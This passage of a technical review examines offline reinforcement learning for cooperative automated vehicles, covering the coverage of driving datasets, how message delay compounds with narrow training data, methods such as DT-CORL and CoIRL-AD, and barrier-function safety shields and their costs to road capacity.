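CooperScene's 53,000 images, recorded by three cars at ten frames a second, amount to only about half an hour of driving. Sixteen of its scenes are at junctions, four are on motorway ramps and four are in car parks. The team varied the routes and timed the cars to reach each meeting point together, so the dataset contains far more encounters than half an hour of ordinary traffic would. But staged encounters are a poor guide to how often each kind of conflict happens, and four ramp scenes can't cover much of what happens in a merge.

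CooperScene's tasks are detecting vehicles and predicting their motion. Its radio measurements could help engineers simulate a realistic link, where messages get lost or arrive late as the cars move. But the measurements don't show how a cooperating driver or policy would respond to that link, because the team arranged the encounters in advance.

Simulation can supply more partners. In *SV2V-RSim* (2026), every vehicle within a set range of the main car has its own sensors, so the car can choose which vehicles to use data from instead of being limited to one or two fixed partners. But this dataset is also for perception, and a simulated partner drives as its programmers decided. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of perception for automated vehicles, notes that simulated datasets offer control and repeatability, while real ones have more realistic surroundings and sensor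 noise.

*CooperDrive* (2026) comes closer to the missing kind of record, with real vehicles that plan their paths using each other's detections. In one test, a car shares the track of a vehicle that the other car can't see, and the receiving car plans a smooth, early stop. Getting from perception to a finished plan takes 89 ms on average. A log of such drives could include both what a car received and what it did next. It would still not show two learned policies adapting to each other, because CooperDrive uses a conventional planner and only the receiver has to adapt in this test.

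### One car learning from human records

Narrow data can cause problems even in a simple task. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a single car to follow the one in front, using the real driving dataset INTERACTION. The dataset contains only observations of traffic, so the team had to work out how to use it for offline reinforcement learning. They tested four algorithms on the real data and on data augmented with a simulator built from the recordings. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (Liu, Xie and Xiong, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that limited coverage leads to unsatisfactory control. If the recordings cover too little for car-following, merging probably needs much broader data, because cars must also negotiate gaps.

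In *Roadside Units Assisted Localized Automated Vehicle Maneuvering*, Wang, She and colleagues (2024) trained a single car at a junction on human driving data from a roadside unit. In training, a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm scored lower than plain imitation. Adding imitation to the algorithm raised its score to about 0.58, the same as imitation alone. One would expect this if the records contain too little evidence about actions the human drivers did not take.

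In a simulator, the combined policy still crossed the area up to 17.38% more efficiently than a conventional driving system, with comparable safety. Wang and colleagues envisage a separate policy for each junction, with versions for different times of day and weather. This would match each policy to the conditions where it drives, but dividing the records into smaller sets would make rare events even scarcer in each one.

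Zheng and colleagues measured a much larger failure when they applied conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, to nuScenes. Its average collision rate was 3.40%, compared with 0.22% for a planner trained by imitation, and its paths averaged 4.67 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.66 metres. They blame the data, which consist mostly of good driving and so give the algorithm too few bad outcomes to learn from. Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions didn't make up for that missing experience here, though one implementation can't show that every conservative method would do so badly.

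CoIRL-AD trains two planners side by side. One imitates the human drivers. The other tries alternative paths inside a learned model of driving and gets rewards for avoiding collisions and staying close to the human path. Every 100 training steps, the method compares their scores. If the gap is moderate, the weaker planner's network weights move halfway towards the stronger one's. If it is large, the weaker planner copies the stronger one's weights. Without this exchange, the second planner's estimates of future reward grew rapidly and its paths moved away from human driving, which is the extrapolation error familiar from simpler tasks.

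CoIRL-AD reduced collisions most, compared with imitation, in an unfamiliar city. On the standard nuScenes test, it lowered the average collision rate from 0.22% to 0.18%, a reduction of about a fifth. When the planners were trained only on Singapore and tested in Boston, it lowered the rate by two-thirds, from about 0.69% (inferred from the paper's combined score) to 0.22%. These results also suggest that training on a single city's records can triple the imitation planner's collision rate, although the Boston test scenes may simply be harder.

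The evidence from difficult scenes is weaker. Zheng and colleagues selected 2,247 moments at which either planner strayed far from the human path, and on these CoIRL-AD cut the collision rate by about a quarter, from 0.34% to 0.25%. They also report a large drop on the 124 moments with collisions, from 18.8% to 15.2% over three seconds. But that group contains every collision in the full test, so the proportional improvement has to be the same as in the full test, about a fifth, and adds no evidence that the method is especially good at hard cases.

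All of these nuScenes figures come from comparing planned paths with recordings, in which the other road users can't react. They also depend on few events, since the three-second rates correspond to roughly 23 colliding plans for imitation and 19 for CoIRL-AD.

### Changing the mixture of drivers

Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) changed the training data directly in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*. Their policy controls one car using camera images alone, choosing among 4,096 possible paths. They trained it on a fixed set of drives in a realistic simulator built from nuScenes, then tested it in the same simulator on 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazardous scenes, in which another vehicle approached from the side or front or stopped in the car's way.

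The training drives came from several behaviour policies. VAD and VADv2 are planners that learned by imitation, and the researchers added random errors of different sizes to their paths. Another behaviour policy chose its paths entirely at random. With the same algorithm and reward throughout, the results were:

| Source of the training drives | Ordinary route completed | Hazardous scenes with a collision |
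|---|---|---|
| VAD with small errors | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| VAD with larger errors | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Random paths | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| VAD with small errors, plus random paths | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| VAD with small errors, plus VAD with larger errors | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| VADv2 with small errors | 56.5% | 83.1% |

More variety in the data did not always help. Adding the drives with larger errors to VAD with small errors cut hazardous collisions from 45% to 28%, but adding random drives raised them to 75%. Noguchi and Yamamoto think the best data combine nearly good driving with mistakes a car can recover from.

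The researchers suggest that random drives contain so many absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, that continuing ahead looks good by comparison. The policy then keeps going even when it should stop. Data from VAD with small errors instead repeatedly show ordinary actions ending in collisions, which makes the policy more cautious. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis separately.

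Part of the apparent safety comes from driving less. The policy with the fewest collisions in hazardous scenes completed, on average, less than half of its route in ordinary ones. In the paper's main comparison, it also collided in 51% of ordinary scenes, compared with 36% for the policy whose training mixture included random drives. Someone who tested only ordinary scenes would therefore choose the policy that is far worse in an emergency.

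The results also depended on whom the policy imitated. The algorithm normally pulls the policy towards a "pseudo-expert" path that it builds from nearby human drives in nuScenes. Without this pull, 87% of hazardous scenes ended in a collision. A moderate pull reduced this to 28%, but a much stronger one raised it to 49%. When the policy instead imitated the drivers in its training data, many of whom drove badly, it collided in only 18% of hazardous scenes but completed just 16% of the average ordinary route.

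This is strong evidence that the mix of offline data can change a single car's behaviour. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because there were only 20 hazardous scenes and even the best policy crashed far too often for real use. Learned drivers also never negotiated with each other in the experiment, so it can't show which mix would teach two cars to share a gap.

### Many cars at a motorway on-ramp

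Liu, Xie and Xiong trained a group of CAVs offline to reduce congestion where a slip road joins a motorway. They used SUMO to simulate a section of China's Hujin expressway, with 2,500 vehicles an hour on the main road and 1,800 on the slip road. The CAVs, which made up 15% of the traffic, controlled only their own acceleration and could reduce congestion by adjusting their speed before the merge.

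The data came from 1,000 simulated runs, or about one million transitions. Predefined controllers drove the CAVs with different amounts of exploration, and the traffic conditions varied at random. The data were probably much more varied than the same number of steps from careful human drivers.

Each CAV has information only about nearby traffic. During training, the method combines these partial views to estimate traffic density and average speed in every 300-metre stretch of the road. It also uses the rule that the number of vehicles in a stretch can change only when vehicles enter or leave it. Adding this rule reduced the error in the model's predicted traffic state by 77%.

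Seven neural networks then learn to predict what the traffic will do next. Together they form a world model, a learned simulator in which the CAVs can practise without any new real or simulated drives. If the seven predictions agree, the data probably cover the situation well. If they disagree, training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r=\hat r-\beta\chi,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\chi$ measures the disagreement and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each practice run lasts at most five steps, and ends early if the disagreement is too large. The penalty applies to the joint action of all the CAVs, so it can discourage an unfamiliar combination even when each car's own action is common in the data.

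The best offline policy cut average travel time by 19.79%. Online training cut it by 26%:

| Training method | Average travel time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control of the CAVs | 145.81 s | — |
| Offline, with all local observations joined together | 135.90 s | 6.8% |
| Offline, with the physics-based traffic estimate | 120.69 s | 17.2% |
| Offline, with the traffic estimate and practice in the world model | 116.96 s | 19.8% |
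| Online MAPPO | 107.93 s | 26.0% |

The best offline method therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from online training, while the simplest achieved about a quarter. Most of the difference between the two offline methods came from the better traffic estimate, which saved 15 seconds, while practice in the world model saved almost 4 more. This is encouraging for anyone with limited records, because traffic physics can improve the estimate without new driving data. The remaining 9-second gap between the best offline method and online training shows roughly how much time is lost by relying on fixed data, though the methods may differ in other ways too.

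Liu, Xie and Xiong report travel time, waiting time and lost time, but no collision rate. Their reward encourages traffic flow and discourages hard acceleration or braking, but has no term for collisions. The experiment also requires only fairly loose coordination. If one CAV slows down at a bad moment, a queue may form, whereas two merging cars that choose the same gap may crash. A 20% cut in travel time is therefore no evidence that the cars would merge safely.

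All the offline methods used the same data, so the experiment can't show how quickly performance would fall with narrower coverage. The researchers did not test with data from real roads or with unreliable sensing and communication, and they leave both to future work.

### From drone recordings to a simulated junction

In *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with real traffic data from inD, a dataset of drone recordings at junctions in Germany, and then moved to a simulator. The recordings show clearly where everyone goes but contain no pedal or steering signals. The team estimated each driver's actions from changes in speed and heading, as described in an earlier version of the work, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025).

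The offline stage combines conservative Q-learning with imitation to train three separate policies, for cars turning left, going straight and turning right. Each can learn how human drivers respond to surrounding traffic, but none trains with the other two. This leaves the coordination problem from the go/yield example unsolved.

The second stage uses MAPPO to train the policies together in CARLA, where the cars can learn from the results of their joint actions. A roadside computer uses its view of the whole junction to control one to three CAVs. The rest of the five vehicles are ordinary simulated cars, and there are up to three pedestrians. This stage also adds an attention mechanism to the networks so that they can give more weight to the road users that matter most at that moment.

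The final failure rates were 0.01% with one CAV, 0.03% with two and 0.02% with three, which correspond to one, three and two failures in 10,000 test episodes. These differences are too small to show that three CAVs are safer than two. Three failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.09%.

A conventional driving system, Autoware, failed in 5.31% of episodes when controlling one car. Yu and colleagues count both collisions and timeouts as failures and don't give separate totals, so Autoware may have failed some episodes by waiting too long. The learned policy also had the advantage of training at the test junction. It failed just as rarely with three CAVs on a map of a real campus junction, though the traffic there was simulated.

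The drone recordings of human driving made training faster. The full system reached stable performance after about 250 episodes in CARLA, while the same system without the offline stage took more than 800. A version with the offline stage but without attention or separate policies for each turn took about 500. However, the recordings couldn't provide experience of the new policies interacting with each other.

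After the offline stage alone, the cars' reward was about 112% of the average in the recordings, but Yu and colleagues give no collision or failure rate for that stage, so it is unclear how safely the cars would have driven. Putting two of the offline policies at the same junction before any online training would have been a simple way to measure how much coordination they had learned from the recordings.

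## What happens when a policy learned from delay-free logs meets delayed messages?

Delayed messages and narrow training data together probably harm a driving policy more than their separate effects suggest. A car that receives delayed messages has to predict the current situation, and its predictor learned from the same narrow logs as its policy. In an experiment on a simulated running robot, a longer delay barely affected a policy trained on mediocre runs but severely degraded one trained only on expert runs. Two other robots showed no such effect, and no published driving experiment seems to have tested delay and narrow data together.

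### How one weakness feeds the other

Suppose a car follows another at 50 km/h and its newest message is 0.5 seconds old. The message shows that the car in front has just begun to brake at 6 m/s². A predictor that had learned from emergency stops would expect the braking to continue. But nobody in these records braked hard, so the predictor learned that cars roughly hold their speed over half a second. It therefore places the front car too far ahead by

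$$\tfrac12\times 6\times 0.5^2=0.75\ \text{m},$$

and overestimates its speed by 3 m/s.

The speed error is more dangerous than the position error. Braking at 6 m/s², the front car would need 16 metres to stop from its predicted speed but needs only 10 from its true speed. With the position error added, it will stop about 7 metres short of where the following car expects.

This error requires both weaknesses. If messages were fresh, the car wouldn't have to predict the present, so a bad predictor would do no harm. If the predictor had learned from hard braking, it could allow for the half-second. (If the braking began after the measurement, no predictor could know about it, and the delay alone would be to blame.)

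The policy then chooses an action, such as holding its speed, for a situation that doesn't exist. The gap shrinks until it is shorter than any in the records, and the policy has to extrapolate too. Zhan and colleagues describe this loop for predictors and policies trained separately on fixed data. A small departure from the records makes the prediction worse, which leads to a stranger action and a larger departure.

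The records may also lack cases where the car in front brakes and the car behind carries on, even if braking and carrying on are each common in them. The recorded drivers could see brake lights immediately, so they braked soon after the car in front did. A car with delayed messages carries on for another half-second.

Delay and narrow data don't always reinforce each other. At a crossing, a prediction that misses a neighbour's braking has the neighbour arriving too early, which is the safer error. A policy that learned from cautious drivers may keep such long gaps that half a second of delay hardly matters. If narrow data already make a policy fail, delay can't make it much worse.

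### Learning to handle delay from records without it

Zhan and colleagues designed DT-CORL for policies that train only on delay-free logs but must act on delayed observations. They knew of no earlier method that did this without further online training. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to act under delay by imitating an undelayed one, but Zhan and colleagues class this among the methods that need such training. DeFog is more similar to DT-CORL, as *OnDeFog* (2026) describes it as an offline method for handling dropped observations.

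DT-CORL works as follows:

1. Build delayed inputs. For a delay of $\Delta$ steps, take the recorded state from $\Delta$ steps ago and the actions since then (the augmented state, $x_t$). The log also contains the true present state $s_t$, so each such input comes with the right answer.
2. Train a belief model, a learned predictor of the present. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It reads $x_t$ and estimates every missing state up to the present one, $\hat{s}_t$.
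3. Train the value function on the estimated states instead of the recorded ones. It then learns with the prediction errors it will have to work with after deployment.
4. Improve the policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\hat{s}_t,\hat{a}_t)-\alpha\lVert a_t-\hat{a}_t\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\hat{a}_t$ is the policy's action in the estimated state and $a_t$ is the recorded action. The second term is the usual penalty for departing from the records, with strength $\alpha$.

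5. After deployment, keep a list of the last $\Delta$ actions, estimate the present from them and the newest observation, and let the policy act on that estimate.

Building delayed inputs requires no new recordings, but the belief model's training examples still contain only events from the log. If the log has no hard braking, for example, the training examples won't have any.

The design of the belief model comes from *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025). The model predicts all the missing states together, which avoids the errors that build up in step-by-step prediction. It is also faster than a diffusion model, which refines its answer over many passes. For a 16-step delay, Zhan and colleagues' transformer took 22 ms and the diffusion model took 665 ms. In a car that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, the diffusion model would add more than six steps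 to the existing delay.

Training the values and policy through the belief model made a large difference. Zhan and colleagues compared DT-CORL with a version whose belief model trained separately and then stayed fixed. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the separate version's average score fell from 92.1 at a four-step delay to 68.3 at sixteen steps. DT-CORL's fell only from 101.2 to 98.5. (Random actions score about 0 on this scale and an expert about 100.)

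### What the robots could and couldn't do

The maze tests show a much larger loss. In the simplest maze, a four-legged simulated robot has to walk to a goal. Zhan and colleagues gave two standard offline methods the augmented state as input and compared them with DT-CORL:

| Method | 4-step delay | 8-step delay | 16-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded actions | 60.7 | 62.3 | 31.0 |
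| Conservative Q-learning | 72.3 | 44.0 | 12.7 |
| DT-CORL | 83.3 | 76.7 | 40.0 |

Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, lost 82% of its score as the delay grew from four steps to sixteen. DT-CORL performed best at every delay, but it still lost 52% of its score, slightly more than the 49% that imitation lost.

The results for the two standard methods fit the compounding argument. Conservative Q-learning beat imitation with a delay of four steps but scored less than half as much at sixteen. Imitation doesn't estimate the value of actions, so it can't choose an action because of a false estimate. But the larger input at long delays may make values harder to learn, which would produce the same pattern.

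In a second version of the same maze, DT-CORL scored only about as well as imitation, and in two larger mazes every method scored below 10. A method designed to handle delay but meant to learn online scored zero in all four mazes, so designing for delay is little use if the method can't learn from fixed records.

Zhan and colleagues also reduced the training data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the delay fixed at eight steps. DT-CORL scored 27.8 with all the data, 15.3 with three-quarters, 12.0 with half and 9.8 with a quarter. The version that combined a separate belief model with conservative Q-learning fell by about the same proportion, from 8.9 to 3.1.

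This is weaker evidence about narrow data than it looks, because using a quarter of the records mostly makes the data sparser. For cars, it would resemble recording the same drivers on the same roads for fewer hours, whereas a narrow dataset might include no drivers who brake hard.

### Separate losses or a real interaction?

The HalfCheetah data test has no delay-free comparison, so it can't show whether delay makes scarce data more harmful. With delay, cutting the data to a quarter lowers the score by 18 points, or about 65%. Suppose the policy would score 50 with full data and no delay. The published scores would then be consistent with any of three delay-free scores for a quarter of the data. If the policy scored 32, the cut would lower the score by 18 points with or without delay, and the losses from delay and scarce data would simply add up. If it scored 18, the cut would lower the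 score by about 65% with or without delay. If it scored 48, scarce data would be nearly harmless until delay was added, so the two problems would compound.

Another part of the same paper offers better evidence, although Zhan and colleagues don't present it as a test of this question. They trained DT-CORL on several kinds of HalfCheetah data and tested it with delays that varied at random between one step and a maximum:

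| Training data | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps | Up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs by a partly trained controller | 48.2 | 47.5 | 38.4 |
| Runs by an expert controller | 85.1 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| Both | 70.0 | 44.3 | 31.7 |

The policy trained on expert data scored far higher than the others at short delays and far lower at longer ones. When the maximum delay doubled from four steps to eight, its score fell by 85%, while the score of the policy trained on mediocre runs fell by about 1%. Adding the mediocre runs to the expert data more than tripled the score at a maximum delay of eight steps. One would expect this if expert runs contain too few mistakes for the belief model or the policy to learn what happens after one.

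Speed could also explain why the mixed data helps. An expert runs faster, so it moves further during each step of delay, which leaves more to predict. Training on mixed data could simply produce a slower gait that is less sensitive to delay. Each score is also an average of only three training runs.

The hopping robot and a two-legged walker didn't show this pattern. Their expert-trained policies scored above 110 at every delay up to sixteen steps. But in the standard versions of these simulators, a step lasts 8 ms for these two robots and 50 ms for HalfCheetah, so sixteen steps are only 128 ms for the hopper, compared with 800 ms for HalfCheetah. When the hopper's policy was trained on data from a partly trained controller, its score fell from 71.8 at 128 ms to 13.8 at 256 ms. Zhan and colleagues didn't report this test with expert data, so the hopper may show a similar pattern at longer,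 untested delays.

HalfCheetah's delays are the closest in real time to those of shared perception between cars, which can take 300 to 900 ms. Its result is therefore worth taking seriously, although the task involves only a single simulated robot.

### Several vehicles with different delays

Each robot is the only decision-maker in its simulation, whereas a car also has to predict what its neighbours have done since their last messages. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) prove in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each agent's own augmented state is enough for good decisions if the agent can fully observe its own situation and no agent affects another's movement. Traffic doesn't meet the second condition, because cars constantly affect each other's movement.

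Sintes and colleagues compared late observations with equally late actions in a task where two agents, one with no delay and the other with a delay of three steps, had to pass through a single gap in a wall. Both kinds of delay led to similar learning when the agents could pass through each other, but when they could block each other, learning from late observations was noisier and produced a worse joint policy. In theory, both kinds of delay allow equally good policies if each agent uses its full history. Sintes and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortened history the agents received as input, which doesn't contain the other agent's recent actions, and warn that another task could favour late observations.

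The missing actions also make the prediction less accurate. If a neighbour is equally likely to hold its speed or brake at 6 m/s², a network that minimises squared error will predict braking at 3 m/s². After half a second, the predicted speed will be wrong by 1.5 m/s in either case. A model that outputs several possible futures would avoid this averaging, but the policy would then have to plan for all of them.

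In *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give each neighbour its own random delay, so a single observation combines information from several moments. An engineer could produce similar inputs from a delay-free log by shifting each car's record by a different amount. But with ten cars and delays of one to eight steps, the delays of each car's nine neighbours can combine in more than 134 million ways. A network has to learn from a small sample of these combinations how to combine positions from different moments.

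Partners whose policies change are harder to deal with. A robot's leg follows the same physics whatever policy controls it, but in traffic the belief model has to predict other cars, which may also be running new policies. Fu and colleagues train their predictor alongside the policies because the data change as the policies improve. Offline learning doesn't allow this joint training.

Suppose the recorded drivers slowed at 2 m/s² whenever another car approached from the side, while the new CAVs hold their speed and rely on messages. If the data are 893 ms old, a belief model trained on those drivers places each CAV 0.8 metres farther from the crossing than it is, which makes the other CAVs more likely to choose Go. Even if the records covered this situation thoroughly, the model could still predict wrongly, because the CAVs behave differently from the recorded drivers.

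Fu and colleagues tested their method in simple movement games and StarCraft battles. Without compensation, delay brought the win rate close to zero in two of the three battles. With compensation, agents in the simpler games performed almost as well as agents without delay, and their performance fell only slightly when some delays were longer than any in training. Fu and colleagues also found that predicting one step at a time worked better under long delays than predicting the present state directly, which seems to contradict the case for direct forecasting. This may be because their direct predictor learned only the final state, while the one in DT-CORL learns all the states in between.

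A varying delay on a single stream of data seems easier to handle. DT-CORL scored between 77 and 86 on the hopping robot across four delay distributions with the same average. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) trained an agent with delays of 0 to 20 steps and found that it still performed well when tested mostly on shorter or longer ones. But the test delays stayed within or very close to the training range, and the agent learned online. A group of cars would have unknown, changing and unequal delays, all of which Zhan and colleagues leave to future work.

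### The missing driving experiment

No published cooperative-driving experiment appears to vary both message delay and the coverage of the training data while testing their combined effect. The closest is by Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniV2X*. They trained a planner on a large set of single-car recordings and then on cooperative recordings, in which a roadside unit reports the objects it detects. They varied the share of cooperative data and, separately, delayed the messages:

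| Condition | Average path error |
|---|---|
| All the cooperative data | 0.853 m |
| 1% of the cooperative data | 0.889 m |
| Messages 500 ms late | 0.853 m |

Delaying the messages and cutting the cooperative data both made little difference, but the test could hardly have detected an effect. Plentiful messages reduced the average path error by only 5.6% compared with none, and by 11.9% on a difficult subset, so the planner had little to lose when messages were late. It also learned most of what it needed from single-car recordings, so cutting the cooperative data did not reduce its general driving experience. The test was also limited to comparing planned paths with recordings.

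CoDriving, the system in *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024), learned by imitation from logs of a simulated expert, then drove in closed-loop tests with messages up to 600 ms late. Its driving got worse as the delay grew. The training data stayed the same throughout, so the tests can't show whether broader logs would have reduced the decline. The logs were also narrow in one important respect. The cooperating cars started next to each other and followed the same route, so CoDriving would have had few chances to learn how two CAVs settle a conflict at a crossing.

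Other studies cover either delay or offline data. Smith and colleagues varied the delay, but their policies learned in a simulator, where they could gather any experience they lacked. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) trained communicating agents offline on expert, noisy and mixed-quality data. Its dataset includes who received each message, which driving logs lack, but the work isn't about driving or delay.

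The gap exists partly because researchers have mostly studied offline learning and cooperative driving separately. Zhang and colleagues found that offline learning for driving had mostly dealt with single vehicles, and called for datasets that record whole groups. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) reports that most current cooperative systems assume ideal or simplified communication channels. Most V2X datasets also allow only comparisons with recorded paths, according to *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even with realistic delays added, a policy's mistakes in these tests can't lead it into the unfamiliar situations where the compounding would occur.

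## Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

The best-supported safeguards against late messages are training with delay and a safety shield. Both require little computation, but the shield needs larger gaps between cars when its data is old, which can noticeably reduce how many cars a road carries. Safeguards against narrow data have weaker support. Most of their tests measure travel time or distance, and the one that counts collisions showed no clear reduction.

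### Training with late messages

Training with delay adds almost no work on the road, because the extra work happens beforehand in a simulator. On Smith and colleagues' simulated highway, the shielded policy trained with a two-step delay had far fewer collisions than the one trained without delay. An engineer still has to choose between training with a fixed delay, which suits only a link whose delay is very steady, and training with varying delays.

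Varying the delay during training doesn't seem to make cars slower. On the one-tenth-scale cars, the policy trained with delays of zero to five steps finished 1.5 to 2.3% sooner than the one trained with a fixed two-step delay, and neither collided. In simulation, it earned 12% more reward than the two-step policy with one low-level controller and 4% less with another, so varying the delay did not consistently reduce reward. Smith and colleagues give no figures for a policy trained with a two-step delay and tested with a five-step delay, which would be the most direct test of whether varying the delay is worthwhile.

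This safeguard covers only delays like those in training. If a van blocks the link for twenty steps, a policy trained with delays of at most five steps has not learned to act on data that old.

### Timestamps and prediction

If messages carry timestamps, a car can extrapolate old positions to the present, as in the crossing example. The timestamps add only a few bytes, and the extrapolation takes very little computing.

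Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, show why a controller needs an accurate estimate of the delay. Their simulated car starts at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at a steady 14 m/s, and its acceleration commands take effect 1.2 seconds late. A controller that ignored the delay violated both the minimum distance and the braking limit. A controller that predicted 1.2 seconds ahead kept the same distance as a car with no delay, but one that assumed a delay of 0.6 seconds again let the car get too close. An engineer who programs in a typical delay, instead of reading each message's timestamp, risks underestimating the delay in the same way.

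Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, also report that prediction helped in simulations of a connected truck that responds slowly to commands. In both papers the delay is in the vehicle's own response, so the controller has a complete list of the commands still to take effect, but a car compensating for a late message has no such list for its neighbours.

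### The barrier-function shield

Smith and colleagues' shield uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is zero or more when the situation is safe. For a car following another, $h$ can be the spare distance, meaning the actual gap minus the gap the car needs. The shield allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h,$$

where the constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the spare distance may shrink. If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, 10 metres of spare distance may shrink at up to 10 m/s, and 1 metre at up to 1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all. A car that starts safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

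The policy's choice first becomes a reference command $u^{\mathrm{ref}}$, such as an acceleration. The shield then finds the command $u$ that changes it least:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

and to the car's limits on speed and acceleration. If the reference command already satisfies everything, it passes through unchanged.

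Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 32 metres. The follower must keep 3 metres plus 1.8 seconds of travel, the values in Kiss and colleagues' simulation:

$$h=d-3-1.8\,v=32-3-27=2\ \text{m}.$$

Here $d$ is the gap and $v$ is the follower's speed. While the speeds are equal, only the follower's acceleration $a$ changes $h$, at a rate of $-1.8a$. With $\gamma=1$, the condition becomes $-1.8a\ge-2$, so the car may accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s². The shield therefore reduces a policy output of 2 m/s² to 1.1 m/s² and leaves an output of 0.5 m/s² unchanged.

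Each of the small cars solved this problem ten times a second on its onboard computer, without a central coordinator. The shield prevented most collisions in simulation and didn't seem to slow the cars down. Smith and colleagues write that the unshielded small cars were sometimes faster, but in their published times, the unshielded cars were 1 to 8% slower than delay-aware shielded cars with the same controller, perhaps because collisions slowed them down.

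### The extra gap for old data

The shield needs a larger margin when its information about other cars is old. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and starts to brake just after sending a message. The follower, also at 15 m/s, relies on that message for another 0.2 seconds and travels 3 metres before it reacts. If both cars then brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, so the final gap is 3 metres shorter than it would have been with instant information. The follower must therefore start with 3 metres more:

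$$\Delta d=vA_{\max}=15\times0.2=3\ \text{m},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the greatest age at which the car will still use a message. The extra distance is the same whether both cars brake gently or hard. Any delay in the follower's own response adds to it, so brakes that take 100 ms to act would require another 1.5 metres.

In the barrier function, this means raising the time gap from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds. At 15 m/s the follower now needs a gap of 33 metres but has only 32. The condition becomes $-2.0a\ge1$, so the shield makes the car brake at 0.5 m/s² where it previously allowed acceleration.

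Smith and colleagues enlarge their margins for old data in this way but don't give the size, so the loss of road capacity in their system is unknown. A rough calculation suggests it can be large. If cars 4.5 metres long travel at 15 m/s with a gap of one second, a lane carries about 2,770 cars an hour. Adding 3 metres to each gap cuts this to 2,400, or 13% fewer. With shared perception data that are 893 ms old, the extra gap is 13.4 metres, and the lane carries about 40% fewer cars.

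The car could keep a smaller gap when messages are fresh, but it can't widen the gap instantly when they become old. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead, it needs 3 seconds to widen the gap by 3 metres.

### When the guarantee breaks

The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the assumptions behind $h$ are true. If the margin allows for messages 0.2 seconds old and the car uses one that is 0.5 seconds old, the gap at 15 m/s is 4.5 metres too short. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 6 m/s², the follower needs another 4.7 metres even with no communication delay. A wet road or a heavy load can make the follower brake less strongly than the vehicle model assumes.

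Kiss and colleagues add a margin for prediction errors. It is largest when the car is close to breaking the distance limit and shrinks as the spare distance grows, so it seldom affects a car with plenty of room. With this margin, the car that assumed half the true delay stayed within its distance and braking limits. If the error exceeds what the margin allows for, the theory guarantees only that the car stays within a wider limit, which may not be safe.

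A shield that allows for errors in general may not be enough for delay. *5G-enabled Safe and Robust Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for CAV Coordination* (Miao and Han, 2025) describes the shielded system that had 15 collisions when Smith and colleagues later tested it with late messages. Its barrier functions already allowed for inaccurate information about other vehicles from sensors or communication. But a late message about a braking car always makes the car look farther ahead than it is, while random noise errs in both directions. The newer shield includes a margin for delay and still didn't prevent every collision in simulation, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed there.

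Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. For example, keeping the required distance might take braking at 8 m/s² when the car can brake at only 6 m/s². Kiss and colleagues derive a test for whether the distance and braking limits are compatible, and point out that adding a robust margin can make compatible limits conflict. A larger margin may therefore not be safer if the car starts applying it too late.

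In Smith and colleagues' system, the car makes an emergency stop when no safe action exists. This is probably the best remaining choice in most cases, but it doesn't always prevent a collision. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² still hits a stationary car 10 metres ahead at about 8 m/s. An emergency stop can also cause a rear-end collision, particularly in a platoon.

### Falling back on the car's own sensors

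A car can stop using messages once they reach a set age and rely on its own sensors. Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, analyse a controller that makes this fairly easy. The car measures the gap and the speed of the vehicle ahead with its own sensors, and messages add only the speeds of connected vehicles farther ahead. Below the speed limit, the requested acceleration is

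$$u=c_0\left(V(d)-v\right)+c_1\left(v_1-v\right)+\sum_k c_k\left(v_k-v\right).$$

Here $V(d)$ is the target speed for a gap of $d$, $v_1$ is the measured speed of the vehicle ahead, and each $v_k$ is a speed received by radio. The constants $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_k$ set how strongly the car responds to each. If messages stop, the last sum disappears and the car keeps following the vehicle ahead.

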